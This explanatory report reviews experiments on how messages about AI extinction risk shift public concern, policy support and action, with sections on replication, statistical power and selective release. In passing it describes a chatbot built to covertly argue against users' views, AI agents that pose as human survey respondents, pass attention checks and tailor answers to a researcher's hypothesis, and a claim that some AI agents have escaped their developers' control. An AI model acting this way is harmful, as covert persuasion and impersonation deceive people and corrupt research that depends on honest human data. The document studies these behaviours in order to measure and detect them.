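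Participants in these experiments were also paid to have the conversation. Allowing for the cost of reaching people, Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, but they think traditional methods are currently much easier to scale up. A chatbot about extinction needs people who are willing to start talking, whereas an advertisement can reach people who never asked for it. Those willing to talk may resemble the audience at Harvard more than the general public.

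## How large are the effects, how long do they last, and do they lead to action?

Messages about AI catastrophe typically shift people's answers by a few percent of the scale immediately after reading. Nobody knows how much of that shift remains a month later, though in political experiments between a third and a little over half usually does. The link to action is weaker still, because the messages that change opinions most are often not the ones that get people to act.

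### The estimates side by side

In the table, "not comparable" means that the result can't be converted into a shift in concern about AI catastrophe.

| Study | Design | Sample | Outcome | Raw shift | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, Study 1 | Randomised, control group | 3,000 Americans | AI's capability for existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28 | 7.0% |
| Hoes and Gilardi, Study 3 | Randomised, control group | 4,800 Americans | The same, 1–5 | +0.25 | 6.3% |
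| Hoes and Gilardi, Study 3 | Randomised, control group | 4,800 Americans | The same, 1–10 | +0.31 | 3.4% |
| Travis M. | Randomised, short or long descriptions | 403 Americans | Concern about 16 dangers, 0–4 | +0.14 | 3.5% |
| AI Impacts, main round | Before and after, one control text | 500 Americans | Probability of extinction or disempowerment | +1.3 points | 1.3% |
| Otto | Before and after, no control group | 500 Americans and Dutch | Probability of extinction | +6.8 points | 6.8% |
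| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | Before and after, no control group | 350 Americans | Probability of extinction | +4 to +11 points | 4–11% |
| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | Before and after, no control group | 350 Americans | Concern, 0–10 | +0.7 to +1.5 | 7–15% |
| Kestin and Soares | Before and after, no control group | 89 people at a talk | Probability of extinction or disempowerment | +6.4 points | 6.4% |
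| Menon and Zhang | Randomised, control group | 2,440 Americans | Worry about losing work to AI | Modest rise | Not comparable |
| Ward and colleagues | Randomised, one victim or statistics | 1,794 people in three countries | Concern about AI risks | Larger rise for one victim | Not comparable |
| Social Change Lab | Randomised | 3,467 Britons | Willingness to act, as an index | Extinction 14, jobs 58 | Not comparable |
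| Wilson | Asked only afterwards | 100 people | Whether concern had changed | 79% said it rose | Not comparable |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Forced choice between messages | 1,063 Americans | Most and least compelling message | Extinction last of six themes | Not comparable |

Only the three Hoes and Gilardi rows measure the effect of an extinction message compared with no message. In Travis M.'s survey, both groups read about the dangers, so the 0.14 points measure the effect of extra detail. The before-and-after rows also include the effects of anything else that changed people's answers between the two surveys.

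Changes that cover the same share of the scale can also differ in relative size. The news items in Otto's summary and the Harvard talk each raised the average by between 6 and 7 points. The news readers' average rose by half from 13.5%, while the Harvard audience's rose by about an eighth from 50.5%.

### Are these effects large by the standards of politics?

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on framing in politics and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. By the usual convention, a d of about 0.5 is medium and 0.2 is small.

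The 0.28-point shift in Hoes and Gilardi's first study would be a medium effect (d = 0.5) only if the standard deviation of the ratings were 0.56, which would be unusually close agreement on a five-point scale. If the standard deviation was about 1, d was about 0.28, which is closer to small. Comparing this result with other framing experiments slightly understates the headlines' effect, though, because many of those experiments compare two opposing frames that pull people in different directions, whereas Hoes and Gilardi compared their headlines with no headlines.

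Campaign advertisements seem to have larger effects in surveys, but mostly because researchers report those effects differently. In Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of people who supported lower college fees for undocumented immigrants by 13.5 percentage points. In an earlier experiment, an advertisement against a higher minimum wage had an effect of 9.7 points, or 5.9 after adjusting for differences between the samples. Chatbots had effects of 20.3 and 13.6 points on the same two issues.

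These figures are the percentage of viewers who became supporters. If 13.5% of viewers each moved one step on a five-point scale and nobody else moved, the average would shift by 0.135 points, or 3.4% of the scale. So an advertisement that persuades one viewer in seven may have about the same average effect as a few extinction headlines.

All these participants were paid to watch, read or chat. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for a month. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever it could do so naturally. Those users' opinions shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, which Velez and colleagues liken to the effect of campaign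 advertisements on candidates' popularity. Another group had one openly persuasive conversation at the end, and their opinions shifted by 0.36 standard deviations.

Part of the gap arose because many users never encountered the arguments. Basic income came up at least once for only 60% of them, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. If the other 40% didn't change at all, the average effect on those who did encounter it was:

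0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057

That is still only about a sixth of the open conversation's effect. Passing remarks apparently persuade people less than a sustained argument does, or their effect fades before anyone measures it.

Extinction headlines would also have a smaller average effect outside a survey, where fewer people would read them carefully. If one in ten people who saw them read them as carefully as a paid participant and the rest were unaffected, a 0.28-point effect would shrink to an average of 0.028 points.

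Results from real elections are even more discouraging. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments, and their best estimate was that campaign contact has no effect on which candidate Americans choose in general elections. Party loyalty probably explains much of that. Fewer people have a settled, partisan view of AI, so a campaign about it may meet less resistance.

### How much is left after a month?

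None of the AI-risk studies in the table appears to have resurveyed participants days or weeks later, so the best guide to how long the effects last is research on other topics.

Newspaper opinion pieces have fairly durable effects. In two experiments published in 2018, Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby randomly assigned thousands of people, including journalists and policy professionals, to read one of several opinion pieces or none. They asked about the issues again 10 and 30 days later. Roughly half of the initial effect remained after 10 days, and there was still a clear effect after 30.

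Some of the effect of a conversation with a chatbot also lasts for weeks. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Nature, 2025), chatbots argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. According to a referee's summary of the manuscript, the typical shift was 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of it remained more than a month later. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that praised it, and 60% of the effect remained three weeks later.

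The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which questioned 2,782 Britons again five to ten months after a conversation about a policy. Chatbots had initially moved opinions by 12.9 points out of 100, and 1.9 points of that shift remained. Human persuaders, who included champion debaters and professional canvassers, had moved opinions by 7.3 points, and the 0.4 points that remained were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

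Suppose a talk raises someone's estimate of the risk from AI by 6 points, from 20% to 26%. If a third of the shift survives the first month:

6 × 1/3 = 2 points

The estimate is then 22%. It would be a mistake to keep removing two thirds every month, since after ten months that rule leaves almost nothing:

6 × (1/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001 points

About a seventh of the chatbots' effect remained at the long follow-up, after a typical wait of ten months. At that rate, 0.9 of the 6 points would remain, with a margin of error from 0.2 to 1.5. Opinions apparently slip back quickly at first and then much more slowly.

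A campaign could also repeat its message. If each monthly repetition added 6 points and a third of the accumulated shift lasted until the next one, the total just after each message would climb toward 6 / (1 − 1/3) = 9 points, then fall to 3 before the next. This estimate is optimistic, because repetition probably brings diminishing returns. At Harvard, people who already knew the arguments well moved much less than newcomers did. Velez and colleagues checked opinions weekly and saw no clear sign that the effects added up over eight weeks of doses, but the doses were very small.

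Questioning participants again later would also help show how sincere their first answers were. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an effect lasting months is hard to explain as politeness toward the researchers. If the Harvard audience's estimates were still 2 points higher a month after the talk, social pressure in the room would be much less likely to explain the whole rise.

### When the other side answers

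Most of the AI studies gave people one side of the argument. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman showed in 2007 how much that matters. In one of their experiments, people read about a proposal to limit urban growth. The strong argument for it was that it would protect open space, and the strong argument against it was its economic cost. The weak arguments included an appeal to community spirit.

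A strong argument changed people's opinions when they read it alone. When they read strong arguments on both sides, their opinions ended up close to those of people who had read neither. Repeating a weak argument didn't make it strong, and presenting a weak argument against a strong one could push people further toward the other side.

Chong and Druckman identified the strong arguments beforehand by asking other people how effective they found them. These ratings predicted which arguments would persuade, which gives some support to message rankings like the one by Trippenbach and colleagues. In the AI Impacts polls, however, the ratings hardly predicted persuasion.

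The order of the messages matters if they arrive some time apart. In later experiments, published in 2010, Chong and Druckman found that people tended to side with whichever message they had read most recently, since the earlier one had already faded. The 6-point example shows why. Suppose a reassuring article, strong enough to lower the estimate by 6 points, appears a month after the talk:

2 − 6 = −4 points

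The person ends up less worried than before the talk, even though the two messages were equally strong. People who formed a definite opinion while reading the first message held on to it better. It might therefore help campaigners to ask an audience to commit to a view, as well as informing them.

Amsalem and Zoizner also found small effects in the more realistic experiments, which used competing frames. On AI risk, the closest test is the first AI Impacts round, where printing objections beneath the arguments apparently reversed their effect. Campaigners now face organised opposition from technology executives and from critics who call extinction talk a sales pitch, so the one-sided results in the table are probably close to the most a single message can achieve.

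### Does more fear mean more support for rules?

Many people want AI regulated whether or not they expect a catastrophe, so a frightening message has little room to add support. The conservatives and liberals in Engagious's focus groups backed all six proposed policies regardless of their fears. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analyses a survey in which 93.4% of those who thought current regulation wasn't strict enough supported legal requirements for AI, as did 72.9% of those who thought it was already too strict.

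Suppose a message were so effective that a tenth of the population moved from the second group to the first, and their support for legal requirements rose to match. Overall support would go up by:

0.10 × (93.4 − 72.9) ≈ 2 points

In the experiments, worry and policy support also did not always change together. The forecasts Menon and Zhang showed participants raised worry about jobs but did not change support for any of the policies in the study.

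Demanding policies leave more room for support to grow. Support for a six-month pause in AI training rose by 15 points in the Existential Risk Observatory's survey, although it had no control group. Fear might also affect how strongly people hold a view they already have. Before the Harvard talk, 93% of the audience agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, including 73% who strongly agreed. Afterwards, 96% agreed, including 85% who strongly agreed. Strong supporters may be more likely to write to a legislator or vote on the issue, so a poll that records only agreement could miss the change that matters most to a campaign.

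Frightening material might also make people doubt that rules can work. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* reports that after reading the "Doomsday" packet, 97 people saw AI's effect on society more negatively and were less confident that testing can make AI systems safe. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their views changed about humans losing control of AI, the question closest to existential risk.

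The evidence for a change was overwhelming for the question about society, which was the same before and after. It was weaker for testing. The researchers asked different questions about testing each time and gave everyone the same set first, so the second set may simply have drawn more pessimistic answers. They could check this against the people who read the other packets, who answered the same questions. If the drop is real, it is a problem for campaigners who use fear to build support for mandatory testing. Frightened readers may want something stricter or decide that nothing will help.

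### From concern to action

Hoes and Gilardi asked participants about supporting and signing a petition but don't report the results in their main text. The third study dropped both questions, so the findings on action, unlike those on capability, have no replication. An estimate of how extinction headlines affect signing would be more useful to campaigners than another rating of capability.

On other subjects, persuasion can get many more people to sign petitions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots talk to British adults about real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study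 and 19.7 in the second, compared with chats on a neutral topic.

This result does not necessarily contradict Amsalem and Zoizner's finding that frames have negligible effects on behaviour, because the chatbots did much more than emphasise one aspect of an issue. They spent about seven minutes asking for one specific, easy action, which people could take as soon as the conversation ended.

In the second study, the researchers gave the chatbots eight strategies. Supplying facts about the issue changed opinions the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Combining all the techniques increased signing by 23.7 points, and helping people plan exactly how they would act increased it by 21.2.

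Across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first study, the correlation between the effect on opinion and the effect on signing was only 0.05. With so few versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, which rules out a close link but not a moderate one.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who already did. If AI risk works the same way, a campaign that wants signatures should find people who are already worried and ask them to sign. The average rise in public concern would be a poor measure of its success.

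Persuading people to act once may not change what they do later. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the same research group also had chatbots ask people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The chatbots raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. When participants had another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the chatbots' nor the canvassers' earlier appeals had a detectable effect.

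The clearest warning against measuring concern in place of action comes from climate research. In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues published a test of eleven short interventions on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. They measured belief in climate change, support for policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a tedious task that paid for trees to be planted.

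| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making the problem feel closer | 2.3% |
| Policy support | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | 2.6% |
| Sharing information | Provoking negative emotions | 12.1% |
| Effort to plant trees | None | None |

A different intervention worked best for each of the first three outcomes, and several of the eleven led people to do less of the tree-planting task. Perhaps those participants had less patience after an intervention, or felt they had already done their part. Frightening people worked best for sharing, which takes one click. A campaign that chose its AI messages by how often people shared them could end up with the most alarming one and still struggle to get people to attend a meeting.

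## Do the results replicate?

The best-replicated result on AI-risk messages is that extinction headlines make AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi, who found this effect, measured nearly the same effect in their first and third studies. Their data and code are public, but nobody else appears to have rerun the experiments or reanalysed the results.

A repeat by the same team is good at ruling out luck. If the headlines did nothing, each study would have a 2.5% chance of showing a significant rise, so the chance of two in a row would be:

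0.025 × 0.025 ≈ 0.0006, or about 1 in 1,600

All three studies had the same design and recruited through Prolific, so they could share a flaw in the method that repetition might not expose. An outside team would write its own headlines, use a different survey panel and have no stake in the answer.

### Who has repeated what?

The closest thing to outside support is Johanna's master's dissertation at Oxford, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*. It describes randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of three articles. All three articles said that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused on the danger, one on promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

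The frightening article had the largest effect on perceived risk. It raised the share of people who called the existential risk "extremely high" from 2% to 9%, and cut the share who called it "extremely low" to a third of the control group's. Estimates of how likely such a catastrophe was within five and ten years followed the same pattern. Hoes and Gilardi report no such result for likelihood in their main text. All three articles also raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI.

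The dissertation wasn't designed to repeat anyone's experiment, so it is at most a conceptual replication. Johanna also admits to testing too many things without robust hypotheses.

| Finding | Repeated by the same team | Tested by others |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction headlines raise AI's perceived capability for catastrophe (Hoes and Gilardi) | Yes, though the effect was weaker on a longer scale | Not directly, but Johanna found a similar effect on perceived risk |
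| Extinction headlines don't reduce concern about present harms (Hoes and Gilardi) | Yes, and the one sign of a reduction did not return | No known replication |
| Arguments about human failings raise risk estimates most (AI Impacts) | No, since only one of the four polls was large | No known replication |
| Messages about jobs beat those about extinction (Trippenbach and colleagues) | No known repeat | Clearer Thinking and Social Change Lab found the same order with other methods |
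| News items raise awareness of extinction risk (Otto) | Yes, with new items four months later | No known replication |

The Existential Risk Observatory's repeat of its news survey is weaker evidence than it seems, because neither round had a control group. Something other than the news items could have raised people's answers both times. The four AI Impacts polls aren't replications of each other, because Grace and Young changed the texts between rounds and the direction of the effect reversed. Grace and Young invited others to analyse their data, but nobody appears to have published an analysis.

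The findings about dates, single victims and the Harvard talk each come from one experiment or event. Some of the psychology behind them is also weaker than it once looked, because large replications of research on death reminders and psychological distance found little or no effect. Summary websites also cite a "Yale" study in which concern rose by 28%, but no published study seems to match it.

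### What 69 hypotheses do to a 5% threshold

If none of Hoes and Gilardi's 69 hypotheses were true, testing them at the 5% level would still produce about 3.5 false positives on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁹, or 97%. The same people answered many of the questions, so the tests aren't quite independent and false positives would tend to cluster.

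Some of the hypotheses are presumably true. Suppose 10 of the 69 are, and the experiments detect 8 of them. The other 59 would produce about 3 false positives, so about 3 of the 11 apparent discoveries would be wrong, and the results alone wouldn't show which ones.

A common remedy, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own threshold. With 69 tests, the threshold is 0.05 × 1/69, or about 0.0007, for the smallest p-value, 0.05 × 2/69 for the second smallest, and so on. The researcher finds the largest p-value that is below its threshold, then accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value. On average, this keeps false positives to about 5% of the accepted results.

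Hoes and Gilardi report ten effects of extinction headlines in their main text. Seven were significant before correction and three afterwards. Of the four that lost significance, two came from Study 2 and did not replicate in Study 3, so they were probably false positives. The other two came from Study 3 and were in the same direction as significant results in Study 1, so they may well be real effects that the stricter threshold excluded.

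### How many readers does a comparison need?

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

n = 15.7 / d²

An experiment needs about 390 people per group to detect a difference of d = 0.2 between the effects of two messages. It needs about 1,570 per group to detect a difference of 0.1, because halving the difference quadruples the required sample size.

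Few studies of AI messages are that large, even recent ones. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Meijuan Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment from April 2026 that varied who warned people about AI, from scientists to AI companies. It had 635 Chinese participants in 12 groups. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial that Cornell's ethics office approved in June 2026, has a target of 250 people in each main group. The table applies the formula in reverse, assuming equal groups.

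| Study | People per group | Smallest difference it would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach*, four texts | 25 | d = 0.79 |
| AI Impacts, main round | 45 | 0.59 |
| Otto, ten news items | 50 | 0.56 |
| Meijuan Zhang, two sources compared | 106 | 0.38 |
| *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* | 250 | 0.25 |
| Johanna | 300 | 0.23 |
| Menon and Zhang, two dates compared | 610 | 0.16 |
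| Hoes and Gilardi, Study 3 | 1,200 | 0.11 |

Studies that question people both before and after a message need fewer participants, because they can subtract much of the difference between individuals. If people's two answers have a correlation of r, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.7, about half as many people are enough. Even then, a study with 50 people per item could detect only differences of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, and most differences between messages are probably much smaller.

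Researchers who study AI and jobs have used larger samples. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, more than in Hoes and Gilardi's three studies combined. They measured opinions and also recorded signatures on real Change.org petitions.

### Why small studies exaggerate

A small study that finds a significant effect will usually overstate it. Suppose a message has a true effect of 0.1 standard deviations, and a researcher compares 50 readers with 50 non-readers. The standard error is √(2/50), or 0.2, so only a measured effect above about 0.39 counts as significant. The result can reach significance only if chance raises the estimate to about four times the true effect, and the published estimate includes that error.

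If many researchers ran this experiment, about 8% would get a significant result. Those significant estimates would average 0.48 in size, nearly five times the true effect, and about one in eleven would have the wrong sign. With 1,570 people per group, 80% of researchers would get a significant result, and their estimates would average 0.11.

This may partly explain why the original experiment on time and abstract thinking, with 32 participants, found an effect of 0.92, while the large replication found 0.08. A campaigner who reads that a message had a huge effect on 100 people should expect a much smaller effect if the experiment is repeated, even if everyone involved was honest and competent.

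### One article per frame

Johanna had only one article for each emotional tone, so some other property of the articles could explain the results. Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory raised this possibility in a comment, and a larger sample wouldn't rule it out. The hopeful article told readers about ways to reduce the risk, and they found regulation more likely to work. Readers also found the frightening article less credible. The experiment shows that these three articles had different effects on perceived risk, but another writer's frightening article might have had a larger or smaller effect.

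The solution is to treat texts as a sample, in the same way as people. If each frame has n readers spread evenly over k texts, the standard error of the difference between two frames is:

standard error = √(2/n + 2τ²/k)

Here τ (tau) is how much the effects of different texts using the same frame typically vary. No study of AI messages gives a good estimate of it, so the value used here, 0.1 standard deviations, is an assumption. With one text per frame, this variation alone gives the difference between two frames a standard error of 0.14. Two frames that are equally persuasive on average could then appear to differ by as much as 0.28 standard deviations because of the wording, even with a million readers.

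| Difference between frames | Texts per frame | Readers per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | about 780 |
| 0.1 | 32 | about 3,100 |

These numbers give roughly 80% power. A researcher would need slightly more texts because they must also estimate how much the texts vary. If the texts vary less than assumed, fewer would be enough.

Trippenbach and colleagues used three messages per theme. Hoes and Gilardi used five headlines per frame, which averages out some quirks of wording, but everyone in a group saw the same five, so the researchers couldn't tell how much the headlines differed in effect. Ward's experiment paired a single-victim version of each story with a statistical version. Pairing removes the differences between topics, which are probably the largest source of variation, but the two versions can still differ in ways unrelated to victims.

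### Tests that nobody publishes

Campaign groups test messages for their own use and are not obliged to publish the results. They may release a test because it supports their strategy or helps raise money, and withhold one that found no effect. There is no evidence that AI campaigners do this routinely, but outsiders cannot easily check.

Even honest numbers can mislead if a group releases only the best one. Suppose a group tries ten messages on 50 people each and none of them has any effect. The best of ten random results is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero, so the winning message will appear to have an effect of about:

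1.54 × √(1/50) ≈ 0.22

That is close to the effect that extinction headlines plausibly had in Hoes and Gilardi's studies. A reader who sees only the winner cannot know about the other nine.

Pollsters can also make support look higher by choosing which question to report. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for AI oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how the question framed it. The Institute published the whole range, but a less scrupulous group could have reported only the 78%, which is 19 points above the lowest result. By contrast, Engagious reported that its recommended sequence of messages works across both ideologies, but didn't give scores that would let readers compare it with the alternatives.

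Public registration helps if it happens before the test. The registry entry for *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* keeps part of the plan private, but anyone can see that the trial exists and ask what happened to it. A campaign group could also register its test this way and keep its wording secret until the campaign was over.

### Are the respondents human?

Most of these studies recruit people online and pay them a small sum, which gives participants a reason to have AI answer for them. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that gave an AI model an invented age, income and education, let it remember its earlier answers, and had it type at human speed with occasional typos. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. When instructed to type 17 if human and the first digits of pi if an AI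 model, it always typed 17.

The most worrying result for framing experiments is that the program could infer a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that confirmed it. Human participants seem to do this rarely, perhaps because many aren't paying enough attention, whereas an AI model processes every word.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood conflated people who get help from a chatbot, AI agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that operate on a survey platform without human involvement. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second, and that an agent on a platform like Prolific would also have to build up a believable account history. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected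 their reply.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues published better evidence in October 2026, in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people surveyed in person, and kept the five that caught agents without catching many people. They then ran those five on seven platforms. On Prolific, 6% of responses failed at least one test, which was not significantly more than the 2.4% among people surveyed in person. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 41% failed. Some of the failures may come from people who pasted in text. The tests can also miss well-designed agents. One with full knowledge of the tests escaped detection every time, but running it cost $6.23 for each survey that paid $1.

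So the danger depends heavily on the platform. A Prolific-funded study, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, also supports this conclusion. It found likely AI-written text in fewer than 1% of responses from 12 companies, but in about 16% from a thirteenth. In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) interpret the October results more pessimistically, writing that agents are "already corrupting" the systems through which societies observe themselves.

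A simple model shows how much damage AI answers could do to an experiment. If a share c of the answers come from AI:

measured effect = (1 − c) × effect on people + c × effect on AI answers

Suppose a message has no effect on people, but AI agents guess the hypothesis and raise their answers by one point on a five-point scale. The experiment would show a rise of 0.06 points if AI agents gave 6% of the answers, and 0.41 points if they gave 41%. The second figure is larger than any effect on that scale in Hoes and Gilardi's main text. If the agents ignored the message, they would make a real effect look smaller. Hoes and Gilardi collected their data on Prolific in the first half of 2024, before the model in Westwood's program existed, so this problem probably didn't affect their results much.

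People who ask a chatbot for help are harder to catch, and they matter most for open questions. In a pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Some may have had innocent reasons. But the Existential Risk Observatory measures awareness by asking Prolific members to list possible causes of human extinction, and a chatbot would very likely include AI in its list. If 15% of participants in the latest survey had copied such a list (an invented figure), the reported 34% would correspond to true awareness of about 22% among the rest:

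(0.34 − 0.15) / 0.85 ≈ 0.22

Part of the apparent growth in awareness since 2022 could then come from more respondents using chatbots to answer. The Observatory could check this by disabling copy and paste, or by asking some people the question over the phone.

### Would the same messages work now?

Correct findings can still go out of date. Hoes and Gilardi, Menon and Zhang, and AI Impacts all collected their data in 2024, when most people considered extinction warnings a niche subject. Social Change Lab's trial took place in March 2026, six months before Jacob Coxon's resignation. On 9 September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that people outside the AI companies increasingly heard the warnings as a safety alarm rather than a thought experiment about probabilities.

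At the Harvard talk, Kestin and Soares found that people more familiar with the arguments tended to change their estimates less (a correlation of −0.38). More people now know the arguments, so the control group in a new experiment would also have heard the warnings, and the experiment would measure the effect of hearing one more. The 2024 studies came closer to measuring the effect of a first warning.

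A message's measured effect can also shrink when more readers start at the top of the scale. Suppose that, on a five-point scale, a message moves a quarter of the readers who start below 5 up by one point. If 10% of readers start at 5, the average rises by 0.25 × 0.90, or about 0.23 points. If 40% start there, it rises by 0.15, a third less, even though the message is just as persuasive. Policy questions are especially likely to have this problem. In a survey from early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65% of Americans already thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

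The effects could also have grown, because a warning that AI agents might escape their developers' control is easier to believe now that some have. Politics may also matter more. Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, so a message that seemed nonpartisan in 2024 may now sound like one side's position.

Anyone who repeats a 2024 experiment and gets a different result will have to work out whether the first result was wrong or the public has changed. Asking participants beforehand what they have heard about AI risk would help. If the original effect reappears among people who have heard little, the earlier finding was probably sound. The comparison isn't perfect, because people who have still heard little may be unusual in other ways.

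### Twenty messages and one control group

A megastudy deals with several of these problems at once. Researchers test many messages in a single large experiment, compare them all with the same control group and ask everyone the same questions. *Preregistration* (2026) describes the plan for a megastudy on how to strengthen Americans' trust in climate scientists.

The organisers invited other researchers to propose messages and received more than 100. Reviewers who didn't know who wrote them chose 20, including an interview with a scientist, the stories of two former sceptics, a message about scientific consensus and three chatbots. The organisers plan to assign 1,000 people to each message and 2,000 to the control group. Participants must pass attention and bot checks before random assignment, so that a message can't affect who is excluded.

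Because all 20 comparisons share one control group, the megastudy needs 22,000 participants, while 20 separate experiments with the same group sizes would need 60,000. The control group is larger than the others because extra people there improve every comparison. Its members read about neckties, baseball or types of dance. The organisers use three texts so that an oddity in one of them has less influence. AI Impacts used a single text, about music, and could have taken the same precaution.

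The main outcome is a trust score from 0 to 100. The study also records some behaviour, as participants divide money between themselves and a scientific society and can sign up for a climate scientist's newsletter. The organisers will apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the 20 comparisons for each outcome. They calculate a 94% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.15 (about 2.2 points), which is in the range that earlier megastudies found. About a week later, they will resurvey the control group and the readers of the five most effective messages.

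Large groups also make the top message's result more reliable. If all 20 messages worked equally well, the top one would still beat the average by about 0.06 standard deviations through luck. With 45 readers per text, as in the AI Impacts poll, the top one of eleven equally effective texts would beat the average by about 0.24 standard deviations.

Participants may drop out of some groups more than others. A conversation with a chatbot takes more effort than reading a paragraph, and if people who distrust scientists are the first to quit, the chatbot will look more persuasive than it is. The organisers plan to test for uneven dropout and, if necessary, give more weight to remaining participants who resemble those who left.

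A similar study of AI risk could include messages from rival campaigns and publish every result, which would leave less room for selective release. But an exact copy of the climate design would show which message works best without showing much about frames, because it has at most three messages of any one kind, and six of its 20 messages are the only one of their kind. Suppose researchers divided 20,000 readers among five frames, such as extinction, jobs, children, misuse and real incidents, and again assume that texts vary by 0.1. With four texts per frame and 1,000 readers per text, they could reliably detect a difference of about 0.21 between two frames. With 20 texts per frame and 200 readers per text, they could detect a difference of about 0.11 with the same total number of readers.
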